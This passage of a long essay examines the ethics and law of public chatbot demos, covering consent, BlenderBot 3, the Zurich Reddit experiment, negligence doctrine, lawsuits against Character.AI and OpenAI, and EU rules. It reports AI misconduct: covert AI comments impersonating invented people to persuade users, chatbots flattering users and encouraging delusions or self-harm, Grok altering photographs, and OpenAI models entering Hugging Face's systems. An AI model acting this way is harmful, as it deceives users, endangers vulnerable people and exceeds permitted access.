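No notice can describe a harm that nobody has discovered yet. Van de Poel raises this problem for new technology in general, where the information a rational person would need before agreeing may not exist. Researchers in a drug trial usually know at least the possible effects, even when they are unsure of the probabilities. This creates a tension in the testing defence, because visitors can know less about what they are accepting when a demo could reveal more.

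A defender can reply that adults are free to accept unknown risks, as test pilots do. This is persuasive when the worst likely outcome is minor and people can leave when it happens. A visitor can close the page if the chatbot insults them, for example. But the right to withdraw protects only people who notice that something is wrong. It doesn't help someone who has already believed a false answer about a drug, and someone who is growing dependent on a chatbot may not want to leave.

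Even known faults can be hard to describe accurately. Meta's first figure for how often BlenderBot 3 sent inappropriate messages was about one-seventh of the rate that paid readers later found, so a visitor who relied on it when agreeing to take part would have underestimated the risk.

Consent is weaker still for children. Federal rules for research on children generally require a parent's permission and the child's own assent, but a child can get past a box marked "I am over 18" by lying. The Belmont Report also calls for protecting adults who have lost part of their capacity to decide through illness, but someone in a manic episode can still tick the box.

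Bystanders have not agreed to take part. The women and children whose photographs Grok altered had no chance to refuse, and a clearer notice to Grok's users would not have given them one. A visitor who agrees to read offensive statements also can't agree on behalf of the people those statements are about. A developer has to protect bystanders in other ways, such as keeping replies off public feeds and blocking requests about real people.

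Developers could also tell people more after the test. Researchers often do this, and call it debriefing, when advance disclosure would spoil an experiment. If a developer discovers that its chatbot has been recommending a dangerous drug dose, it could search the stored conversations and warn everyone who received that advice. It would need visitors' contact details, which many people would rather not give to a website they only want to try. The developer could make providing them optional and explain why it is asking.

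### Facebook and Zurich

Two disputed experiments show that a well-designed test can have very poor consent. In the first, Facebook and researchers at Cornell University studied whether emotions spread between people on the site. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, about 700,000 randomly chosen users saw slightly more positive language, slightly more negative language, or no change in their news feeds for one week.

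The results, published in 2014, showed that emotions spread, but only slightly. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although users did not know about the experiment. Cornell did not require a full ethics review because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researchers had worked only with the results. The journal later expressed concern that users might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

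The other experiment used language models. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there over several months. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some, a model had guessed the other user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts to tailor the argument to that person.

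In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They argued that asking for consent beforehand would have made the experiment unrealistic. After the moderators complained and Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish.

The Zurich experiment had a lot in common with Kilcher's, but an ethics committee reviewed it. According to the university, the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. A review protects people only if the board can stop the study, but this committee's advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead.

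Both experiments were better tests than the early chatbot demos. They were designed to answer specific questions, compared one group with another, and could have produced disappointing results. The researchers also had an excuse for secrecy, since people may react differently if they know that somebody is manipulating their emotions or opinions. A developer rarely has this excuse for a public demo. Visitors can know that they are testing a chatbot without making the test useless, although publicity may attract hostile visitors, as it did with BlenderBot 3. A developer that is vague about the purpose of its demo therefore has less justification than Facebook or the Zurich researchers had.

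### New technology as a social experiment

Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, discusses why society treated the iPhone so differently from a new cancer drug. The drug would have needed about a decade of trials, while Apple could sell a device with very uncertain social effects without any. One possible reason is that a drug can kill people and a phone usually doesn't, though philosophers of technology had argued for decades that the difference is smaller than it looks.

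In a 1983 textbook, *Ethics in Engineering*, Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. Because engineers can't ask everyone who might live near a chemical plant, a later edition allowed a group to consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to the risk, provided the relevant information had circulated widely. In 1994 Krohn and Weyer wrote of "real-world experiments" and stressed that the risks of a new technology are unpredictable until people use it.

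Van de Poel finds a flaw in consent by proxy. If the group has to be unanimous, a single member can block a technology that would greatly benefit everyone else. If a majority is enough, the members who lost the vote have not consented. A majority vote may still be a good way to decide, but it needs a justification other than consent.

Van de Poel went through the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule and sorted their requirements under general principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Where a requirement did not suit technology, he looked for the concern behind it and wrote a new condition. For example, he replaced individual consent with conditions such as approval by a democratically legitimate body. A majority could still sacrifice a minority, so other conditions require protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits,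 and compensation for irreversible harm.

Review by a public body suits chatbots better than asking users to click to agree, because the body can consider people who will never visit the demo. Such review also makes the developer's task harder, as BlenderBot 3 shows.

| Van de Poel's condition | How BlenderBot 3 did |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Doubtful. Meta ran a small trial first, but not a large closed test with some paid hostile users. |
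| Monitoring | Mostly met. Meta kept conversations and ratings, though the ratings missed most of the inappropriate messages. |
| Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Partly met. Meta could close the demo but did not say what would make it do so. |
| Containment of risks | Partly met. Meta used filters and admitted only adults in the United States, but screenshots spread. |
| Deliberate scaling up | Partly met. Meta went from a small trial to a whole country. |
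| Subjects have information | Met for visitors, as far as Meta knew the faults. |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Not met. No public body had the job of approving chatbots. |
| Subjects can influence the experiment | Barely met. Ratings affected later training, but not how Meta ran the test. |
| Subjects can withdraw | Met for visitors, but not for bystanders. |
| Protection for vulnerable people | Weak. Meta relied on visitors to state their age. |
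| Fair distribution of risks and benefits | Doubtful. The groups it insulted gained little in return. |

Meta did best on the conditions its own engineers could satisfy, such as monitoring, and worst on those that would have given outsiders some power over the demo. That is probably typical, since a company can add a filter without asking anyone but can't approve its own experiment on the public's behalf.

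Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and experience may show that some need revising. A company should not need a vote in Congress before it opens a mildly rude chatbot to the public. For a low-risk demo, an independent panel could serve most of the same purpose if it included people from the groups the chatbot was likely to insult and had the power to delay the launch. A company that wanted to open a chatbot to people in mental distress should have to meet a much stricter standard.

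### The case for watching a release closely

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has questioned whether experiments deserve so much more suspicion than ordinary decisions. For *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that the director had printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, and others that the director had put up posters. A third group read that the director had randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to find out which worked better.

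On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), people gave the badges an average of 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74. In four of the experiments, the researchers also analysed people's reasons. About 18 percent of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about an untested policy. Yet the patients had no more say under the untested policy. Doctors and other healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

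A company that launches a chatbot as a finished product may face less criticism than one that admits uncertainty, collects data and calls the release a test. Meyer and colleagues warn that decision-makers who expect criticism for experimenting may give up on experiments or run them in secret. Critics of public demos could lead companies to do the same, and the public would then face the same chatbot with less chance that anyone would discover its faults.

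Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments as such. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) give the example of a trial of two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 60 percent will object to the trial, although only 30 percent would object to each dessert on its own. The original participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated statistically how each person would have rated both policies. Across seven scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for each person's less-liked policy, so they found no sign of a special dislike of experiments.

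In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, all except the one about self-driving cars, the experiment scored lower than the policy each person liked less. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment while accepting both policies, but 37 percent ranked the experiment as the best option.

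Mazar and colleagues concluded that the effect was neither generalizable nor robust, but Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, pointed out that Mazar's team had reproduced it in a direct replication. Some people probably do object to experiments for poor reasons, but the number varies a good deal with the case.

### When the release would happen anyway

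Meyer's findings support careful observation when the release will happen whether or not anyone studies it. Suppose a company plans to move all its users to a newer version of a chatbot, and both versions have passed its closed tests. Starting with a small share of users and comparing the results is better than switching everybody at once. If another developer has already published a model's weights, researchers who study how people use it add knowledge without adding much exposure. They still have to protect the users' privacy, but it would be wrong to object that they are "experimenting on people".

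The argument is much weaker for a demo that exists mainly to test the model. Meta could have kept BlenderBot 3 in the laboratory, and no visitor would then have read its anti-Semitic remarks. A monitored demo should therefore be compared with no demo, rather than with an unmonitored one. A developer who says that monitoring makes the release safer has already assumed the release, which the test was supposed to justify.

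The claim that a launch would happen anyway also needs scrutiny when the developer controls the decision. A company may be certain to launch a chatbot only because its managers have already promised it to investors. Outsiders can't prevent the launch, so they may sensibly prefer that the company measure the harm. But the company can't use its own determination as an excuse, because it could change its mind.

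Meyer's participants generally found both policies acceptable, but many critics of Galactica and GPT-4chan objected to the release itself and would have objected just as much if nobody had called it an experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly think people disliked what Facebook did to its users rather than the fact that it ran a comparison.

The inconsistency that Meyer and colleagues found can also support stricter treatment of launches. They accept that it is often "perfectly reasonable" to insist on consent before somebody imposes an untested policy. If people should have a say when a developer tests a chatbot on a few thousand visitors, it is hard to see why they should have less say when the developer releases it to a hundred million customers. When research rules depend on a developer's purpose, the developer has a reason to call its chatbot a product. Basing review on how many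 people the chatbot could harm, and how badly, would remove that incentive.

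## When does the law treat such a release as negligent?

Negligence law applies in mostly the same way whether a developer calls its release research or a product, though research ethics rules often depend on that label. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, and a court can apply that standard to a university's demo, a "research preview" or a finished app. The details vary by country and by American state, but most English-speaking countries share the main structure.

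### Four things a claimant must prove

A person who sues a developer for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the developer owed the injured person reasonable care. Courts usually find a duty towards people whom careless conduct could foreseeably injure, so a duty to a demo's visitors is fairly easy to establish if the risk is physical injury. A duty to bystanders is harder to establish, especially when a user injures them on purpose. A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

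A developer is in breach if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, so it matters that rival chatbots refused the requests to undress people that Grok carried out. But industry practice doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not having working radios, although most tug owners did not supply them. AI developers could not escape liability just by showing that they had all skipped the same test.

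Causation means that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is not too remote. If the breach is a skipped test, the claimant must show that the test would have revealed the fault and that a fix would have prevented the injury. This is hard to show for rare failures, which a small closed test would probably have missed. Developers can therefore cite the weakness of closed tests both as a reason to open a demo and, later, as a defence in court.

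Damage means an injury that the law compensates, such as death, physical injury or harm to property. Being insulted is generally not enough, and courts restrict claims for purely psychological or financial harm. Most of the failures that made the early demos notorious would therefore not support a good negligence claim, although this does not show that releasing the models was justified. A false answer that leads someone to take a dangerous dose of a drug could satisfy all four elements of negligence, but BlenderBot 3's anti-Semitic remarks probably could not.

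### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Under this test, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would only reduce the probability, omitting it is negligent if B is less than the reduction in P × L.

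Suppose a closed test costs $300,000 and reduces the chance of a $10 million injury from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected loss falls by $400,000, from $500,000 to $100,000. That is more than the test costs, so skipping it is negligent. If the test reduced the chance only to 3 percent, it would save $200,000, and the developer could reasonably skip it. The developer gets these savings only by fixing what the test finds.

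A defender of public demos can also use the formula, because B includes every cost of a precaution. Suppose visitors to a demo face a 1 percent chance of the same injury, an expected loss of $100,000. A private beta would harm nobody and cost $50,000 more than the demo, so choosing the demo looks negligent. But suppose the beta would miss failures that the demo would catch, and those failures would later cause customers $80,000 in expected harm. The beta's added cost is then $130,000, which exceeds the $100,000 expected loss, so choosing the demo is not negligent under the formula. The developer's case depends on that $80,000, and therefore on the premise that no less harmful test would reveal the failures.

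The developer pays for a test once, but the expected harm grows with the number of people who use the model. A $300,000 test might therefore cost too much for a research institute whose demo will have a few thousand visitors, while a company with 100 million users would struggle to justify skipping it.

The formula needs numbers that developers rarely have, and a developer may run a test because it doesn't know P. Courts ask what a reasonable developer would have known, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to find out. In practice, juries seldom do the calculation and usually decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula also counts burdens and harms without regard to who bears them, so it doesn't address the complaint that the public takes the risk while the developer makes the profit.

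### How the testing defence cuts both ways

Calling a release a test can help a developer in court. A written plan, a small first group of users, close monitoring and a stopping rule are evidence of reasonable care.

The same documents show what the developer foresaw. A company that opened a demo to learn how often its chatbot encourages self-harm can't later say that it never imagined the chatbot would do so. Its position gets worse if it finds a dangerous failure in the logs and keeps the demo open, because it then knows of the danger before the next injury. In many American states, knowingly disregarding a serious danger can also lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant.

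Publishing the results is also legally risky. When state attorneys general (2025) wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flatter users and encourage delusions, they cited OpenAI's own account of what went wrong with its GPT-4o update. American rules of evidence generally stop claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. A company's published analysis of a failure usually has no such protection. Lawyers may therefore advise a developer against the openness that a proper test requires. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving honest reports of harm-testing similar protection.

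A developer is not negligent merely because it releases a model that it knows makes mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The host argued, among other things, that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew could invent such claims. A Georgia court rejected this argument in May 2025 because it would make OpenAI liable no matter how much care it had taken. The decision helps defenders of public demos, but it came from a trial court and concerned a false statement that the journalist did not believe. A court might be more willing to find negligence if a developer released a model it knew tended to encourage suicide.

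### What a warning can do

The Georgia court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be inaccurate. Warnings work best against this kind of claim, because a reader who knows that a chatbot invents facts has less reason to rely on what it writes. They also show that the developer took some care.

A warning is a much weaker defense when the developer could easily have removed the danger. It also has to describe the danger. Someone in distress who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not learn that safeguards may weaken during a long conversation. Bystanders never see the warning, so it can't show that they accepted the risk.

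Developers often combine the warning with terms that limit their liability. Courts may enforce such terms between adults when the loss is minor, but they are more reluctant when someone has been seriously hurt. Minors can usually cancel a contract. Under European consumer law, a standard term may be unfair if it excludes a business's liability for death or injury.

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" at its launch, but that label has no special legal status. It may lower people's expectations, which helps the company against a claim that it misled them, but only if its advertising is equally modest. If a company kept the label on a service that 100 million people used for homework and medical questions, a jury could reasonably treat the label as a formality.

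### Is a chatbot a product?

Negligence depends on how the developer behaved. Under product liability law in most American states, however, the seller of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if it took reasonable care. The defect may be in one badly made item, the design, or the warnings. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a slide presentation for lawyers, explains that a chatbot classed as a product would come under well-developed rules that some people call "highly punitive".

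The classification also affects how much a record of careful testing helps the developer. The record is central to a defence against a negligence claim, but it may not help if a court asks only whether the chatbot was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. Some courts instead weigh a design's risks against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative, which is close to the Hand formula.

A chatbot resembles a product because a company supplies the same design to millions of people who can't inspect it. The main objection to treating it as one is that it provides users with words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. An American appeals court held that the book's ideas and expression were not a product under product liability law. A chatbot's bad advice about mushrooms looks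 similar, but an app can also have design faults that a book can't, such as having no age check or discouraging people from leaving.

Claimants usually plead negligence as well, in case the product claim fails. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) records that in October 2023 the court in California's social media litigation dismissed the product liability claims against Meta and other platforms but let the negligence claim proceed. The platforms had relied heavily on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. A chatbot developer has a weaker argument under that law because its own model writes the replies.

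The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. One of its defences closely matches the argument for public demos. A maker can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what was discoverable rather than on what the maker knew, so a developer that skipped an available closed test could not use it. It also takes into account knowledge that becomes available while the product remains under the maker's control, as a hosted chatbot does.

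### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself at 14 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The complaint alleged that Google had declined to release similar technology on safety grounds, that the founders left Google to develop it themselves, and that their company released the app without adequate safeguards.

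In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) slightly overstates the ruling. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not the ideas its characters expressed, and was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

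The court also did not decide whether Character.AI was defective, whether its makers had tested it badly, or whether it caused Setzer's death. When a court considers whether to dismiss a case, it assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim.

Garcia's case will not produce those findings, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue problems (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The bankruptcy points to a weakness in relying on lawsuits to make developers careful, because the threat of damages is a poor incentive for a start-up that can cause far more harm than it could pay for.

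### Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the issue of rushed testing more directly. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their son Adam killed himself at 16. They allege that Altman moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems did not end Adam's conversations despite detecting how serious they were (Fortune, 2025).

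The second allegation may be easier to turn into a negligence claim. To win on the rushed tests, the family has to show what a longer test would have found. But if OpenAI's systems had already detected the danger, the only question is whether the company should have done more about it.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. These arguments are mainly about causation and don't show that the tests were adequate. The referrals could help either side, since they suggest both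 that a safeguard was working and that the system had more than 100 signs of danger.

The case was still undecided in December 2026, and no court had found that OpenAI tested GPT-4o negligently or that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In February, a San Francisco court had combined the early stages of twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) that the litigation could last for years. On 4 August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

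Other complaints are more specific about the testing. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety tests into one week, and quotes an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. According to Fortune (2025), another suit accuses Microsoft of approving the release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the tests short. That suit concerns a bystander, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself.

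These are also only allegations, and a one-week test is not necessarily inadequate. But a court can order a company to hand over its test plans, results and internal objections. If one of these cases goes to trial, the public may learn much more than OpenAI has published about what closed testing found and could have found.

### What the states want

State attorneys general can enforce consumer protection law without waiting for an injured person to sue. A coalition of 42 attorneys general sent a letter dated 9 December 2025 to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and xAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*). They wrote that they supported innovation but not using residents, "especially children, as guinea pigs" while companies experimented.

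In their letter, the officials asked companies to run reasonable safety tests before releasing a model to the public and to publish the results before each rollout. They wanted outsiders to be able to evaluate models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. After release, they wanted companies to keep a warning permanently on the screen where people type, notify users who had seen dangerous replies, and recall a model if they couldn't stop it from producing them. They also asked for public response times, giving 24 hours as an example for high-risk outputs. Companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to these measures.

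The letter is not law, but it warned that the companies might already be breaking laws on defective products, warnings and deceptive practices. The 24-hour deadline it gives as an example is strict but achievable when people can see the failure. xAI would have met it for Grok's antisemitic posts but not for the image tool. A deadline is less useful for emotional dependence, which may take months to detect.

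Eight states, including several whose attorneys general had signed the letter, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also allege that it hurried from one model to the next without enough safety testing. Florida had already sued, so nine state courts will consider similar claims. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026).

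Being honest about its model can defend a developer against a charge of deception, but it is only part of a defence against negligence. The states' main charge would be hard to make if a demo came with a measured failure rate and nobody advertised it as safe. Closed testing doesn't fully protect a developer either. Iowa's suit includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the states cite the incident in which OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems.

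### Testing on the public under the EU AI Act

Lawsuits usually come after somebody has been hurt, but the EU's AI Act sets some rules for tests in advance. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts an AI system or model on the market or into service, so an ordinary closed test is outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so a developer can't avoid the Act by describing public use as research. This limit makes sense because a system that people use in earnest can harm them whether or not its developer considers it finished.

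The Act defines a real-world test as a temporary one, outside a laboratory or simulation, that gathers data on whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 60 allows such tests before a system goes on the market, on conditions that include the following:

- The developer submits a test plan to the national authority and gets its approval. In most cases, 30 days without an answer counts as approval.
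- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- People who are vulnerable because of age or disability get appropriate protection.
- The developer reports serious incidents. If it can't reduce the danger at once, it suspends or ends the test.

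The people tested must also give informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement. Under Article 61, the developer must tell them beforehand about the purpose of the test, its expected length, any inconvenience, and their right to refuse or leave without giving a reason. It must also explain how they can ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. The developer must date and document their consent and give them a copy. These requirements go well beyond having users tick a box on a web page. Even with consent, the developer remains liable for any damage the test causes.

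These rules would fix many of the faults of the early demos, but they don't apply to most such demos. Article 60 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess people's credit. A general chatbot is not on the list, so its developer can't use this procedure to test it on the public.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that opens a free chatbot demo in Europe is probably putting it on the market rather than testing it, because the Act covers commercial supply even when nobody pays. The company must make clear to visitors that they are dealing with a machine, and the maker of the underlying model has its own duties. But no authority has to approve the demo, and no time limit applies. A research institute might rely on a separate exemption for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, but that would be harder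 to claim for a tool that millions of people use for fun.

Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. When it proposed the amendments, the European Commission also sought to extend Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Neither change creates a procedure for testing general chatbots on the public.

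### How soon must a developer report an incident?

Some laws also require developers to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. The deadlines vary from a day to about two weeks.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
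| EU AI Act, general models that pose systemic risks | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's frontier AI law | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the largest models | 72 hours |

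New York has the shortest ordinary reporting deadline, but the definition of an incident matters more than the number of days. California's law mainly covers catastrophes, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases where developers lose control of a model or someone steals its weights. A single suicide after months of conversation would not normally qualify. The European definition is broader and can include a single death if the model led to it. None of these laws would have required Meta to report BlenderBot 3's insults.

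The deadline for reporting an incident generally runs from when the developer learns of it. A company that never looks for silent failures may therefore never have to report one, and checking random conversations would give it more to report. Regulators could correct this by requiring developers to look for such failures. Reuters reported in December that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026, includes outside audits, but the accord is voluntary.

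### Official action over Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia were the quickest to respond officially to Grok's sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so a day later, less than two weeks after the image feature appeared. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and California's attorney general opened investigations the same month.

The European Commission also opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It had not announced an outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle called the case a test of whether the EU can enforce the law at all. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaking transparency rules. Musk is challenging that fine with the US government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

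The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. None of X's reports covered Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged the controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, X's failure would have begun before Grok altered any photographs, and X could not excuse it by pointing to how quickly users noticed the problem.

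An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the existing ones. That doubt is reasonable, because the ban covers one known abuse, while the duty to assess risks in advance also applies to abuses that nobody has listed. Private claimants are also suing xAI, and one complaint alleges that it did not use "industry-standard guardrails". They will have to prove that allegation, but the refusals by rival chatbots are good initial evidence.
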